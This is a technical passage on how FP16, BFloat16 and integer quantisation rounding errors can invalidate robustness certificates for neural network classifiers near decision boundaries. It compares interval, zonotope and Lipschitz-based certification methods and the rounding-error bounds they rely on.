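# How reduced-precision and quantised inference affect robustness certificates near decision boundaries

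## Certificates, decision boundaries and number formats

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images or other data into a fixed set of classes. It guarantees that the network predicts the same class for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Such guarantees are needed because a network can classify two inputs quite differently even when they look the same to a person, as Jia and Rinard (2020) recount in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. These are called adversarial inputs.

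Almost all the proofs behind these certificates apply to networks that compute with exact real numbers. In practice, computers run networks in number formats of limited precision, often with very few bits to save memory, time and energy. Most operations in these formats introduce a small rounding error. The error hardly matters when one class scores far above the rest, but it can change which class the network predicts when the top two classes have almost equal scores.

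### Logits, margins and perturbation balls

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last usually then applies a simple function to each entry. In most work on certification, this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the argmax rule predicts the class with the largest logit.

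The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the logit of a competing class. A network that outputs logits 4.1, 3.6 and −2.0 predicts the first class, with a margin of 0.5 over the second and 6.1 over the third. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the smallest margin is zero, so that two classes tie for the highest logit.

A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a distance epsilon (ε) of a given input x. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance, while Jia and Rinard measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. Under either measure, x is robust at ε if the network predicts the same class everywhere in the ball, which follows if the margin over every competing class stays positive throughout.

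### Two ways to certify an input

No program can test every point in a ball of real-valued inputs, so a certifier calculates a certified bound, which is a proved lower limit on the margin over the whole ball. It certifies the input if this bound is positive.

One way to compute a certified bound is to carry limits through the network layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses interval bound propagation, which gives every number in a layer a lower and an upper limit, so that the layer's possible values lie in a box. To pass the box through a weight matrix, the certifier runs its centre through the layer like an ordinary input and computes each new half-width as the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so the certifier can apply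 it directly to both limits. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes the final step, in which the certifier takes the worst case, with the true class at its lower limit and all other classes at their upper limits. If the predicted class's logit lies between 4.0 and 6.0 and its only rival's between 2.5 and 3.7, the certified bound is 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3.

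Boxes take little computation but give loose bounds. Suppose two hidden values both equal an input that ranges from −1 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 because a box bounds each value separately, without the relation between them. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) attributes the loss of such relations to layer-wise propagation taking the absolute value of each weight matrix before multiplying the matrices together.

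Linear bounds keep many of those relations. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes, which express each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that range from −1 to 1. In the subtraction above, both hidden values are the same noise term, so it cancels. Applying weights and biases to a zonotope loses no precision. Applying the ReLU loses some, but only for a value whose range, from l to h, has zero in its interior. The ReLU's graph bends at zero, and the method encloses the graph over that range between two parallel lines of slope h/(h − l). For a range from −1 to 3, the slope is 0.75 and the lines lie 0.75 apart vertically, so at a value of 0, where the ReLU returns exactly 0, the enclosure allows anything between 0 and 0.75.

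Lipschitz-based certification needs much less bookkeeping. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin limits how fast the margin can change: between any two inputs, it changes by at most L times the distance between them. Somewhere in the ball the margin may therefore have fallen by L·ε, but by no more, and the certifier only has to check, for each competing class, that

margin at x > L·ε.

With a margin of 1.0, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the certified bound is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The constant L comes from the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each matrix can lengthen a vector). Programs can only approximate these norms, and they must not underestimate them, because too small a value of L would certify inputs that are not robust. Murray reports that the check takes milliseconds per input once L is known.

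The slack is the amount by which an input passes its check, which is 0.3 in the interval example and 0.4 in the Lipschitz one. The actual smallest margin in the ball may be much larger. A global Lipschitz constant has to hold over the entire input space, including regions where the margin changes far more steeply than it does around x, and interval bounds are loose for the reason just given. Because the checks are conservative, some robust inputs fail them. This conservatism also leaves room for rounding error beyond the slack, though the amount is not normally known.

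In the standard terms given by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval and Lipschitz methods aim for soundness and give up completeness. Complete verifiers, which use solvers for logical constraints or integer programs, have no conservative margin to absorb errors, and their precision requires solving an NP-complete problem. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that certifies nothing, which Murray calls vacuous, is sound.

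### The real-arithmetic network and the deployed network

Whether a verifier is sound depends on which version of the network its bounds must hold for. The real-arithmetic network is the mathematical function computed without rounding. The deployed network is the network as it runs, and Szász and colleagues include in it every detail of number representation, hardware, software optimisation and order of operations. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-arithmetic network and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one, and they prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A false certificate is one that the deployed network violates at some input inside the ball, even if the proof about the real-arithmetic network is correct.

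The same weights can produce different outputs depending on the software and hardware that run them. For the convolutional layers alone, Jia and Rinard considered five implementations within PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and found that different implementations usually make different numerical errors. Parallel hardware can also add the terms of a sum in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the output of such a system as the set of all results with non-zero probability. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) observe in *Floating-point arithmetic* that the makers of machine-learning cores often fail to document their arithmetic clearly, which makes it very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on them.

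The certifier's own rounding errors can also invalidate its bounds. This is a separate problem with known remedies, including exact rational arithmetic and interval arithmetic that always rounds the endpoints outwards. Murray distinguishes the two problems because it is easy to assume these remedies guarantee more than they do. Even a certifier that makes no rounding errors proves its theorem only about the real-arithmetic network.

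### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number is an integer of limited length, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. A format with p significand bits has the same number of values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4 or between 512 and 1,024, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Rounding to the nearest value then causes an error of at most half a gap, and relative to the number itself the error never exceeds the unit roundoff u = 2⁻ᵖ. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic, on which most rounding-error analysis rests, puts this into a formula. The computed result of one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division is

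exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

as long as the result is neither too large for the format nor too close to zero.

Three formats matter most for neural networks. *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions* (Higham, 2022) gives their precision and range, and the gap between adjacent representable numbers near 10 follows from the spacing formula that Boldo and colleagues give.

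| Format | Significand bits | Exponent bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value | Gap between neighbours near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 8 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 |
| FP16 | 11 | 5 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ | 2⁻⁷ = 1/128 |
| BFloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁴ = 1/16 |

FP16 and BFloat16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and significand. BFloat16, which Google proposed, keeps the exponent of FP32 and cuts the significand from 24 bits to 8, on the argument that neural networks depend more on range than on precision. It offers about three decimal digits of precision, against four for FP16, and its large values are widely spaced. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (Higham, 2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive numbers. FP16 is eight times as fine, but its largest value is about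 65,500, so a conversion from FP32 can easily overflow.

### Integer formats

INT8 and INT4 have no exponent. A signed INT8 value is a whole number from −128 to 127, and a signed INT4 value is a whole number from −8 to 7. Two parameters relate these integers to real numbers. The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents real zero. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) gives the conversion in both directions. To quantise a real number x, the system divides it by s, rounds to the nearest integer, adds z and clamps the result to the available range. To convert back, it subtracts z and multiplies by s. Some texts, such as *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), define the scale as the inverse of the step size, so a larger scale there means a finer grid.

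Inside the range, the rounding error is at most s/2, whether x is 0.1 or 10. This is the main difference from floating point, where the error shrinks with the number. Outside the range, x is clamped and the error has no limit, so an integer network depends heavily on calibration, the choice of range from sample data.

Some parts of an integer network are less coarse than this. Nagel and colleagues describe hardware that multiplies INT8 weights by INT8 activations (the values passed between layers), adds the products in 32-bit accumulators and converts the sums to INT8 only when writing them to memory for the next layer.

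### Two logits near 10

Suppose the real-arithmetic network gives an input logits of 10.03 for class A and 10.01 for class B. It predicts A with a margin of 0.02.

Suppose the system now rounds these two computed logits to FP16, whose values near 10 are 1/128 apart. The logit 10.03 becomes 10.03125 and 10.01 becomes 10.0078125, so A still has the larger logit. In BFloat16, the values next to 10 are 9.9375 and 10.0625, so both logits round to 10.0. The margin is then zero, and the predicted class depends on how the argmax breaks ties. If it returns the first of several equal entries and B comes before A in the list, the deployed network predicts B.

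With a step of 0.08 and a zero-point of 0, INT8 covers −10.24 to 10.16 and also maps both logits to the same integer, 125, which represents 10.0. INT4 needs a much larger step to reach 10. With a step of 1.5, it maps every logit from 9.75 upwards to 10.5.

Whether such a tie breaks a certificate depends partly on definitions. Jia and Rinard exclude ties by assumption. Szász and colleagues verify that the margin is at least zero, so a tie passes. They note that a margin that is negative in real arithmetic may also round to zero and pass. Murray requires a strictly positive margin in the deployed network, so the tie-breaking rule does not matter. This convention is safer when nobody has checked how the argmax breaks ties.

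Rounding can also widen a margin. Had A's logit been 10.04, BFloat16 would have rounded it up to 10.0625, and the margin would have grown from 0.03 to 0.0625. The rounding threshold is 10.03125, halfway between the two neighbouring BFloat16 values. The inputs 10.0312 and 10.0313 fall on opposite sides of it, so they differ by 0.0001 before rounding and by 0.0625 after, a ratio of 625. Closer pairs on opposite sides of the threshold increase this ratio without limit, which is why a deployed network has no finite Lipschitz constant.

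### Ties and reversals

B did not overtake A in any of these cases, and it could not have, because rounding is monotonic. Boldo and colleagues make this part of the definition of a rounding function, which means that if a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b). The same holds for integers when all logits share one scale and one zero-point, since division by a positive step, rounding and clamping all preserve order. Rounding finished logits to a common grid can therefore create ties but cannot reverse their order.

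Separate grids remove that protection. If A's logit is rounded to an INT8 grid with a step of 0.08 and B's to one with a step of 0.085, A becomes 125 × 0.08 = 10.00 and B becomes 118 × 0.085 = 10.03, which reverses their order. Unequal steps occur in practice. In the per-channel scheme that Nagel and colleagues describe, each output channel of a weight matrix can have its own scale, and each output channel in a classifier's last layer corresponds to a class.

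Errors made while computing the logits can reverse their order even when the logits share a common grid. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in real arithmetic. FP32 cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so it rounds it to 2²⁴ and returns 0. If that sum were the logit of one class and the other class had a logit of 0.5, the network would predict the first class in real arithmetic and the second in FP32, without a tie in either case. The numbers are extreme, but every layer of a real network adds up rounded products, and later layers carry the errors forward and may enlarge them. In some quantised networks, only these errors can change the predicted class. For example, Debbas and colleagues define a network that rounds and clamps its hidden layers but only rescales the sums of its last layer.

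Slack and rounding error can be compared directly because both are amounts of margin. If each deployed logit lies within D of its real-arithmetic value everywhere in the ball, then a margin, being the difference of two logits, is off by at most 2D. A real-arithmetic certified bound larger than 2D therefore guarantees that the deployed margin stays positive. For logits between 8 and 16, the final rounding to BFloat16 contributes at most 1/32 to D. On its own, this rounding could not overturn the interval certificate above, which has a slack of 0.3, though it did erase a margin of 0.02. A Lipschitz check that takes its starting margin from the deployed network must allow for error at both x and the nearby input x′. Murray points out that such a certificate can fail only if the two errors together use up both the slack and the conservatism of the check. The evidence therefore needs to show,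 for each format, how the error accumulated across a whole network compares with the slack that certified inputs actually have.

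## Rounding-error theory for FP16 and BFloat16

A single logit can depend on millions of rounded operations. A certificate for the deployed network must bound the combined effect of their rounding errors at every input in the perturbation ball. Rounding-error analysis derives this bound in stages, first for one operation, then for a dot product, a layer and finally the margin.

### One operation and one dot product

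The standard model limits the relative error of an operation to the unit roundoff u. It breaks down for results very close to zero, where the gaps between floating-point numbers stop shrinking. Murray therefore uses a version with a small absolute error added:

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

The constant a is half the smallest positive number in the format, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in FP32 and 2⁻²⁵ in FP16. The η term applies only to multiplication and division, because a sum or difference this close to zero is always exactly representable. In most networks η is far too small to matter.

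Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products, in which the computer multiplies n weights by n activations and adds up the products. Take n = 3, with the additions running from left to right. The computer rounds each product, then the sum of the first two products, then the total. The first product passes through three roundings, one in its own multiplication and two in the additions, while the third passes through only two. Each rounding multiplies whatever passes through it by a factor 1 + δ. *TAO* (2025), which derives error bounds for floating-point neural networks, unrolls a sum of n terms in the same way. No product in a dot product of length n passes through more than n roundings, so its accumulated factor differs from 1 by at most

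γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The computed dot product is therefore the exact dot product of slightly altered weights, with each weight w changed by at most γₙ|w|. The total error is at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute values of the products.

This argument does not depend on the order of the additions. However a program groups them, each product meets at most n − 1 of them. (Murray's machine-checked proof fixes the left-to-right order, but the bound itself holds for all orders.)

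When n·u is small, γₙ is close to n·u. Many texts replace it with the slightly larger expression nu/(1 − nu), which requires n·u to be below 1. Murray keeps the exact form because it is defined for every n and u. For a dot product of 1,024 terms the values are:

| Format of every operation | n·u | γₙ |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000061 | 0.000061 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| BFloat16 | 4 | 53 |

The BFloat16 entry bounds the error at 53 times the sum of the absolute products, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Murray's certifier rejects any network with a layer where n·u is at least 1. A layer reaches this limit at 2,048 inputs in FP16 and at 256 in BFloat16.

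The error scales with the absolute products, so it can be large relative to the result. If two products are 30 and −29.9, the result is 0.1, but γₙ multiplies 59.9, the sum of their absolute values. The same happens to margins near a decision boundary, where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

### From layer to layer

Murray turns the dot-product bound into a forward recursion over the network's layers. Let z be the vector of exact activations entering a layer and ẑ the vector the deployed network computes instead. At each layer, the recursion tracks a radius r and a deviation bound D such that ‖z‖₂ ≤ r and ‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ D for every input in the ball.

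The radius starts at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, the largest length any input in the ball can have. A weight matrix W multiplies a vector's length by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the bias b adds at most its own length ‖b‖, and the ReLU never increases length. The next radius is therefore ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖.

The deviation bound starts at D₀ = 0 because the input is already in the network's format. At each layer, the matrix product, bias addition and ReLU act on it in turn.

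The computed matrix product is (W + ΔW)ẑ, where each entry of ΔW has magnitude at most γₙ times that of the matching weight. Subtracting the exact product Wz leaves W(ẑ − z) + ΔW·ẑ. The first term is the error from earlier layers and has length at most ‖W‖·D. The second is new rounding error and has length at most γₙ·‖|W|‖·(r + D), where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. ‖|W|‖ can be much larger than ‖W‖ because removing the signs also removes cancellation. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), ‖W‖ is about 1.41 and ‖|W|‖ is 2.

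Adding the bias rounds every entry once more. The error is at most u times the sum of the two numbers' magnitudes, which gives the bound u·(1 + γₙ)·‖|W|‖·(r + D) + u·‖b‖. The ReLU adds no rounding error and never moves two numbers further apart. Murray's theory requires the activation function to be computed exactly, so it excludes functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whose computed values are rounded.

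Collecting the terms that multiply D and the terms that do not gives

D at the next layer = α·D + β, with

κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ),

α = ‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖,

β = κ·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖ + a tiny term for η.

Suppose every layer has 1,024 inputs, ‖W‖ = 2, ‖|W|‖ = 6 and no biases, and that r₀ = 10. In FP32, D is 0.0037 after one layer, 0.015 after two and 0.044 after three. After eight layers it is 3.75, only about 0.15% of the radius, which is then 2,560. Most of the growth in D comes from the radius, which doubles at every layer, and Murray notes that real activations typically have much smaller norms than in this worst case. In FP16 the same recursion fails after one layer, where D is 39, nearly twice the radius of 20.

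### Overflow and underflow

This analysis assumes that no result exceeds the largest number in the format. Overflow is a real risk in FP16, where the limit is about 65,500, and the certifier has to rule it out for every input in the ball.

Checking the size of the final sum is not enough. The sum 60,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 equals 50,000, which lies within FP16's range, but an FP16 accumulator that adds from left to right overflows at 70,000. Murray therefore bounds the sum of the absolute products, which no partial sum can exceed in exact arithmetic, whatever the order. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most

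S = (length of the longest weight row) × (r + D).

His condition requires S·(1 + γₙ), plus the largest bias and a tiny term for η, to stay below the format's largest number. A separate condition requires the same of each individual product. With FP16 arithmetic, 1,024 inputs, a longest row of length 5 and no bias, the factor 1 + γₙ is about 1.65. Activations up to length 2,000 pass easily, since S is 10,000 and the factor raises it to 16,500, well below FP16's maximum of 65,504. Activations up to length 10,000 fail because S is 50,000, which becomes 82,500.

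The deviation bounds depend on there being no overflow, and the overflow checks use the deviation bounds. Murray avoids a circular argument by alternating between them. Each layer's check uses only the previous layer's D, and Murray derives the layer's own D after the check passes.

Some runtimes also replace results very close to zero with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in FP32 and FP64, but not in FP16. To cover such runtimes, he replaces the constant a with the smallest number the format can hold at full precision and allows for the same error in additions. The change is negligible in FP32, but in an FP16 dot product of 1,024 terms it would allow an error of about 0.2 per logit.

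### The certification check

At the last layer the quantity that matters is the margin between the predicted class A and a competing class B. Its error E has the same form as the layer bound, but with the two weight rows w_A and w_B in place of the matrix:

E = (‖w_A − w_B‖ + κ·‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖)·D + κ·‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖·r + u·(|b_A| + |b_B|) + a tiny term for η.

The inherited error is the same for both logits, so only the difference between the rows multiplies it. The new rounding errors come from two separate dot products and may not cancel, so the formula adds the absolute values of the rows.

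Murray's certificate then follows from three inequalities. For any x′ in the ball,

deployed margin at x′ ≥ real-arithmetic margin at x′ − E_ball

≥ real-arithmetic margin at x − L·ε − E_ball

≥ deployed margin at x − E_centre − L·ε − E_ball.

The certifier accepts x if the last line is positive for every competing class and the overflow conditions hold at every layer. The theorem then guarantees that the deployed network predicts class A, without overflow, for every input in the ball that the network's number format can represent. Any x that passes this check also passes the ordinary real-arithmetic check.

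The check subtracts rounding error twice because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the real-arithmetic network. The deployed network computes the margin at x, so the first subtraction, E_centre, allows for the difference between that margin and the exact one. L then limits how far the exact margin can fall between x and x′. The second subtraction, E_ball, allows for the deployed network's rounding error at x′, which may be quite different from its error at x. E_centre uses the radius ‖x‖ and E_ball the slightly larger ‖x‖ + ε, so the two bounds are usually close in size.

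A larger L could not replace these terms, because the deployed network's output jumps at rounding thresholds and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. L also does not depend on the biases, whereas rounding error grows with the activations, which do. Murray produced false certificates at ordinary values of ε by using large biases whose effects cancel at the output, which greatly increase the rounding error without changing L.

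In a network without biases, the rounding terms are roughly proportional to the norm of the input, while L·ε is proportional to the certified distance ε. The rounding terms are therefore larger relative to L·ε when the input has a large norm and ε is small.

Murray replaces part of the worst-case bound with measurements made before a model is deployed. The same network is run in FP64 on the input x to measure how far its last hidden activations lie from those of the deployed format. This distance, plus the very small deviation bound of the FP64 run, replaces D in E_centre. Measuring every x′ is impossible, but the FP64 run also gives a tighter radius for each layer, which is the sum of the measured length of the activations at x, ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, and the FP64 deviation bound. The result is still a proof because every measured quantity has an error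 bound.

### A layer with 1,024 inputs

The recursion uses a single u for every operation, but much hardware uses two formats. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, note that systems commonly store weights and activations in low precision and add the products in high precision, which most specialised hardware does with little or no loss of performance. On general-purpose processors, accumulating in lower precision can still be faster.

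With two formats, γₙ depends on the accumulation format and the final rounding on the output format:

κ = γₙ (accumulation format) + u (output format) × (1 + γₙ).

Murray leaves wide accumulation to future work and notes that the error analysis for it is already established, including by Blanchard and colleagues (2020) for GPU tensor cores. The substitution above is enough for a network with one layer and no biases.

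Let the layer have 1,024 inputs, and let its two classes have opposite weight rows, w and −w, each of length 1. The input has length 10, the observed margin is 0.5 and L·ε is 0.4, which leaves a slack of 0.1. The margin's Lipschitz constant is ‖w − (−w)‖ = 2, so ε is 0.2 and the largest input in the ball has length 10.2. D is zero, because the input is exact and no earlier layer has added any error. Since ‖|w| + |−w|‖ is 2, the two error terms are

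E_centre = 2 × 10 × κ and E_ball = 2 × 10.2 × κ,

and the total is 40.4κ.

| Accumulation format | Output format | κ | Total rounding term | Certified with a slack of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | 0.000061 | 0.002 | yes |
| FP32 | FP16 | 0.00055 | 0.022 | yes |
| FP32 | BFloat16 | 0.0040 | 0.16 | no |
| FP16 | FP16 | 0.65 | 26 | no |
| BFloat16 | BFloat16 | 53 | about 2,200 | no |

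With FP32 accumulation, a thousand additions contribute only 0.002, and most of the total comes from rounding each output once to FP16 or BFloat16. With FP16 accumulation, the rounding term exceeds 20, the largest margin this layer could produce in real arithmetic at x, so no input of this length could pass. The accumulation format therefore matters far more here than the output format, and knowing that a network "runs in FP16" is not enough to tell whether a useful certificate is possible.

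The error bound also depends on how the FP32 accumulator rounds. If it rounds in one fixed direction, the relative error of an operation can reach 2u, as Murray notes. The accumulation part of the total then doubles to about 0.005, which is still harmless in this layer.

A certificate can fail the check and still be true, as in the BFloat16 row. The bound is computed for logits as large as 10, which gives an output rounding error of 10 × 2⁻⁸, or 0.039, per logit. The observed logits are 0.25 and −0.25, where BFloat16 rounding moves a value by at most 0.001. The FP32 sums behind them therefore have a margin of at least 0.498. After subtracting L·ε and the FP32 rounding term, at least 0.095 remains at every x′ in the ball. One sum is then clearly positive and the other clearly negative, and rounding to BFloat16 preserves their signs, so the predicted class cannot change.

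This argument works because the 16-bit rounding comes after all the other arithmetic. In a deeper network, the system rounds to 16 bits after every layer, and later layers combine and amplify the errors, so a general bound has to account for both effects.

### Casting the weights

Developers usually train a network in FP32 and then cast its weights to FP16 or BFloat16. Casting is separate from the rounding during inference, and Murray's theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes the weights are already values in the deployment format.

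Casting the weights replaces the real-arithmetic network with a different one. In the 1,024-input layer, conversion to BFloat16 can change each weight by a relative error of up to 2⁻⁸, so each logit at x may move by up to 0.039 and the margin by up to 0.078. For FP16, the margin may move by up to 0.01. A certificate computed from the FP32 weights does not cover the new network unless it allows for this change.

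The simplest way to account for casting the weights is to certify the network with the cast weights, recomputing its spectral norms, Lipschitz constants and margins. Those weights are exact by definition, so the cast needs no error term. This does not work for rounding during inference. That rounding can also be written as a change ΔW to the weights, but ΔW depends on the input, so no single altered network reproduces it throughout the ball.

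Murray's guarantee covers inputs that the deployed format can represent. If a system casts FP32 inputs to BFloat16, an input of length 10 may move by up to 0.04. Two such inputs that were 0.2 apart could then be almost 0.28 apart at the first layer, and the certificate would have to cover that larger distance.

### Outward rounding and the order of summation

Verifiers that carry intervals or linear bounds through a network usually handle rounding with outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up so that the interval always contains the exact result. In FP32, for instance, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two neighbouring representable numbers, so an outward-rounded addition returns the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) used interval arithmetic and the affine arithmetic behind zonotopes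 to compute absolute and relative error bounds for inference in translated Keras models.

Outward rounding protects the real-arithmetic bound from the verifier's own errors. Szász and colleagues set out conditions under which it also accounts for the deployed network's rounding errors. Suppose the verifier adds the same numbers in the same order and precision as the network. At each step, the network's rounded sum lies between the sum rounded down and the sum rounded up, whichever rounding mode the network uses. By induction, the final interval contains the network's result.

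If the network runs in a lower precision than the verifier, these intervals are too narrow, so DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier, widens them. For an FP32 network, when DeepZ adds two intervals, it extends the result in both directions by 2⁻²³ times the sum of their largest absolute values, plus the smallest positive FP32 number. DeepZ can then compute in FP64 and still allow for FP32 rounding.

DeepPoly gives each neuron a linear lower and upper bound and substitutes these bounds back through the layers until they depend only on the input. According to Murray, its GPU version, GPUPoly, accounts for the network's rounding by moving each product in the substitution outwards to the next representable number and rounding the additions outwards. The extra widths compound through every layer the substitution crosses, whereas Murray's own method subtracts its rounding terms from the margin at the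 end.

None of these methods covers every order of summation. Szász and colleagues prove this with three numbers: 1, 1 and 2²⁴. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, with no rounding, so its interval has zero width. A network that starts with 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2²⁴. The interval does not contain this result, even though the verifier and the network use the same precision and rounding mode.

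DeepZ's widening does not solve the problem. If a network sums nine ones and 2²⁴, a verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound near 2²⁴ + 8. Subtracting 4 for the widening still leaves that bound above 2²⁴, the value the network returns if it adds the ones last. GPUPoly's developers claim that their certificates hold for any order of additions, and Murray takes that claim as given. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order varies at random, despite explicit claims to the contrary.

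A verifier could cover all summation orders by finding those that give the smallest and largest results, but no simple rule identifies them. Adding positive numbers in decreasing order does not always give the smallest result, even though small numbers can be lost to rounding when added to a large one such as 2²⁴. With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, decreasing order rounds upwards at every step and gives 2²⁴ + 6, while increasing order gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general, as a closely related problem is.

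These results are consistent with the γₙ bound, which holds for every order. An interval includes only the rounding that happens in the order the verifier follows, and in the example above there is none. The γₙ bound allows for the most rounding that any order could cause. Adding three numbers takes two additions, so the bound is γ₂ times the sum of the absolute values, or just over 2. Around the exact sum of 2²⁴ + 2, this covers the range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 4, which contains both computed results. For nine ones and 2²⁴, the bound is just over 9 and the actual error in the bad order is exactly 9, so the worst case that γₙ allows for can occur.

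An interval computed for a known, fixed summation order can be much narrower than one that covers every order. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need such strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Murray's method does not need to know the order, but it still assumes a known format, rounding to nearest and no unusual kernels. Its proof does not cover a kernel that computes a layer by a different algorithm, rather than by adding the same products in another order.

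### Mixed-precision analysis

Because the worst-case error in 16-bit accumulation is so large, some researchers look for the dot products where precision matters most. El Arar and colleagues use the condition number of a dot product, which is the sum of its absolute products divided by the absolute value of the result. For the products 30 and −29.9, the condition number is 59.9/0.1 = 599, so small relative errors in the products can become up to 599 times as large in the sum.

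To first order, they show that the relative error of each activation follows the recurrence

new error = c × (rounding error of the dot product + largest error from the previous layer) + rounding error of the activation function,

where c is the condition number of the dot product times that of the activation function. A component with a large c needs more accurate accumulation, and one with a small c can tolerate less.

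Their algorithm first computes a whole layer with a low-precision accumulator and uses the output to estimate c for every component. It then uses a higher-precision accumulator to recompute only the components whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. In tests on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, this often gave a much better balance between computation and accuracy than using one accumulation format for all components.

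The method could reduce the errors that a certificate must cover, but it does not provide a certificate. It estimates the condition numbers from low-precision results, and its analysis applies to one input. A nearby input may have different condition numbers, so the algorithm may recompute different components for it.

### Probabilistic bounds

In practice, rounding errors often partly cancel, since some increase a sum and others decrease it. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) use this in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* to obtain sharper bounds on average. They treat the errors as random variables with mean zero and assume that earlier errors do not change the expected value of later ones. *TAO* makes the stronger assumption that the errors are independent.

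Under the weaker assumption, the accumulated factor of n roundings differs from 1 by at most about λ·√n·u, instead of n·u, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), where λ sets the level of confidence. With n = 1,024 and λ = 5, the full formula lowers the FP16 constant from 0.65 to 0.082, and the chance of exceeding it is at most about 7 in a million. In the 1,024-input layer with FP16 accumulation, the total rounding term would fall from 26 to about 3.3, which is still 33 times the slack.

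The stated probability applies to one chain of roundings. A dot product has a separate chain for each of its 1,024 terms, and summing their failure probabilities gives an upper bound of about 0.8% per logit for one input.

A certificate has to hold for every input vector in the ball, and adding up the chances of failure over all of them removes the probabilistic bound's advantage over the worst-case bound. If each of a vector's 1,024 entries can take only two values, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible vectors. To bring the total chance of failure below 1, even for a single chain per vector, λ must exceed 37.7. The probabilistic bound λ·√n·u is then about 1,206u, which is larger than the worst-case 1,024u.

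The assumption that rounding errors average to zero can also fail. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the same operations on the same numbers always give the same errors, and these need not cancel. When a network adds nine ones to 2²⁴ one at a time, every addition loses exactly 1, so the errors accumulate. An attacker who searches the ball for a failure is looking for inputs that cause this kind of accumulation.

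The assumption does hold for stochastic rounding, in which the hardware rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average error zero. Beuzeville and colleagues take this result from Connolly and colleagues. The deployed network's output is then also random, and bad outcomes are unlikely but still possible. Szász and colleagues require a practically sound verifier to cover every result that has a non-zero probability, so even here the probabilistic bound does not meet their standard.

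Beuzeville and colleagues study backward error rather than certification. Backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make the computed output exact. To first order, the relative error of the outputs is at most the backward error times the network's condition number. Their model also covers activation functions that introduce rounding error, which Murray's does not. He expects that a similar analysis could extend his theorem to such functions, but points out that the bounds of Beuzeville and colleagues, like those of El Arar and colleagues, apply to one execution at a given input and assume no overflow.

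## Error theory for INT8 and INT4 with calibrated scales

An integer network adds up its products exactly, so errors arise only at the few points where it rounds or clamps a value. The size of these errors depends on the scales. Developers usually choose the scales by running the network on sample data, but a certificate has to cover inputs outside that sample.

### One integer layer, step by step

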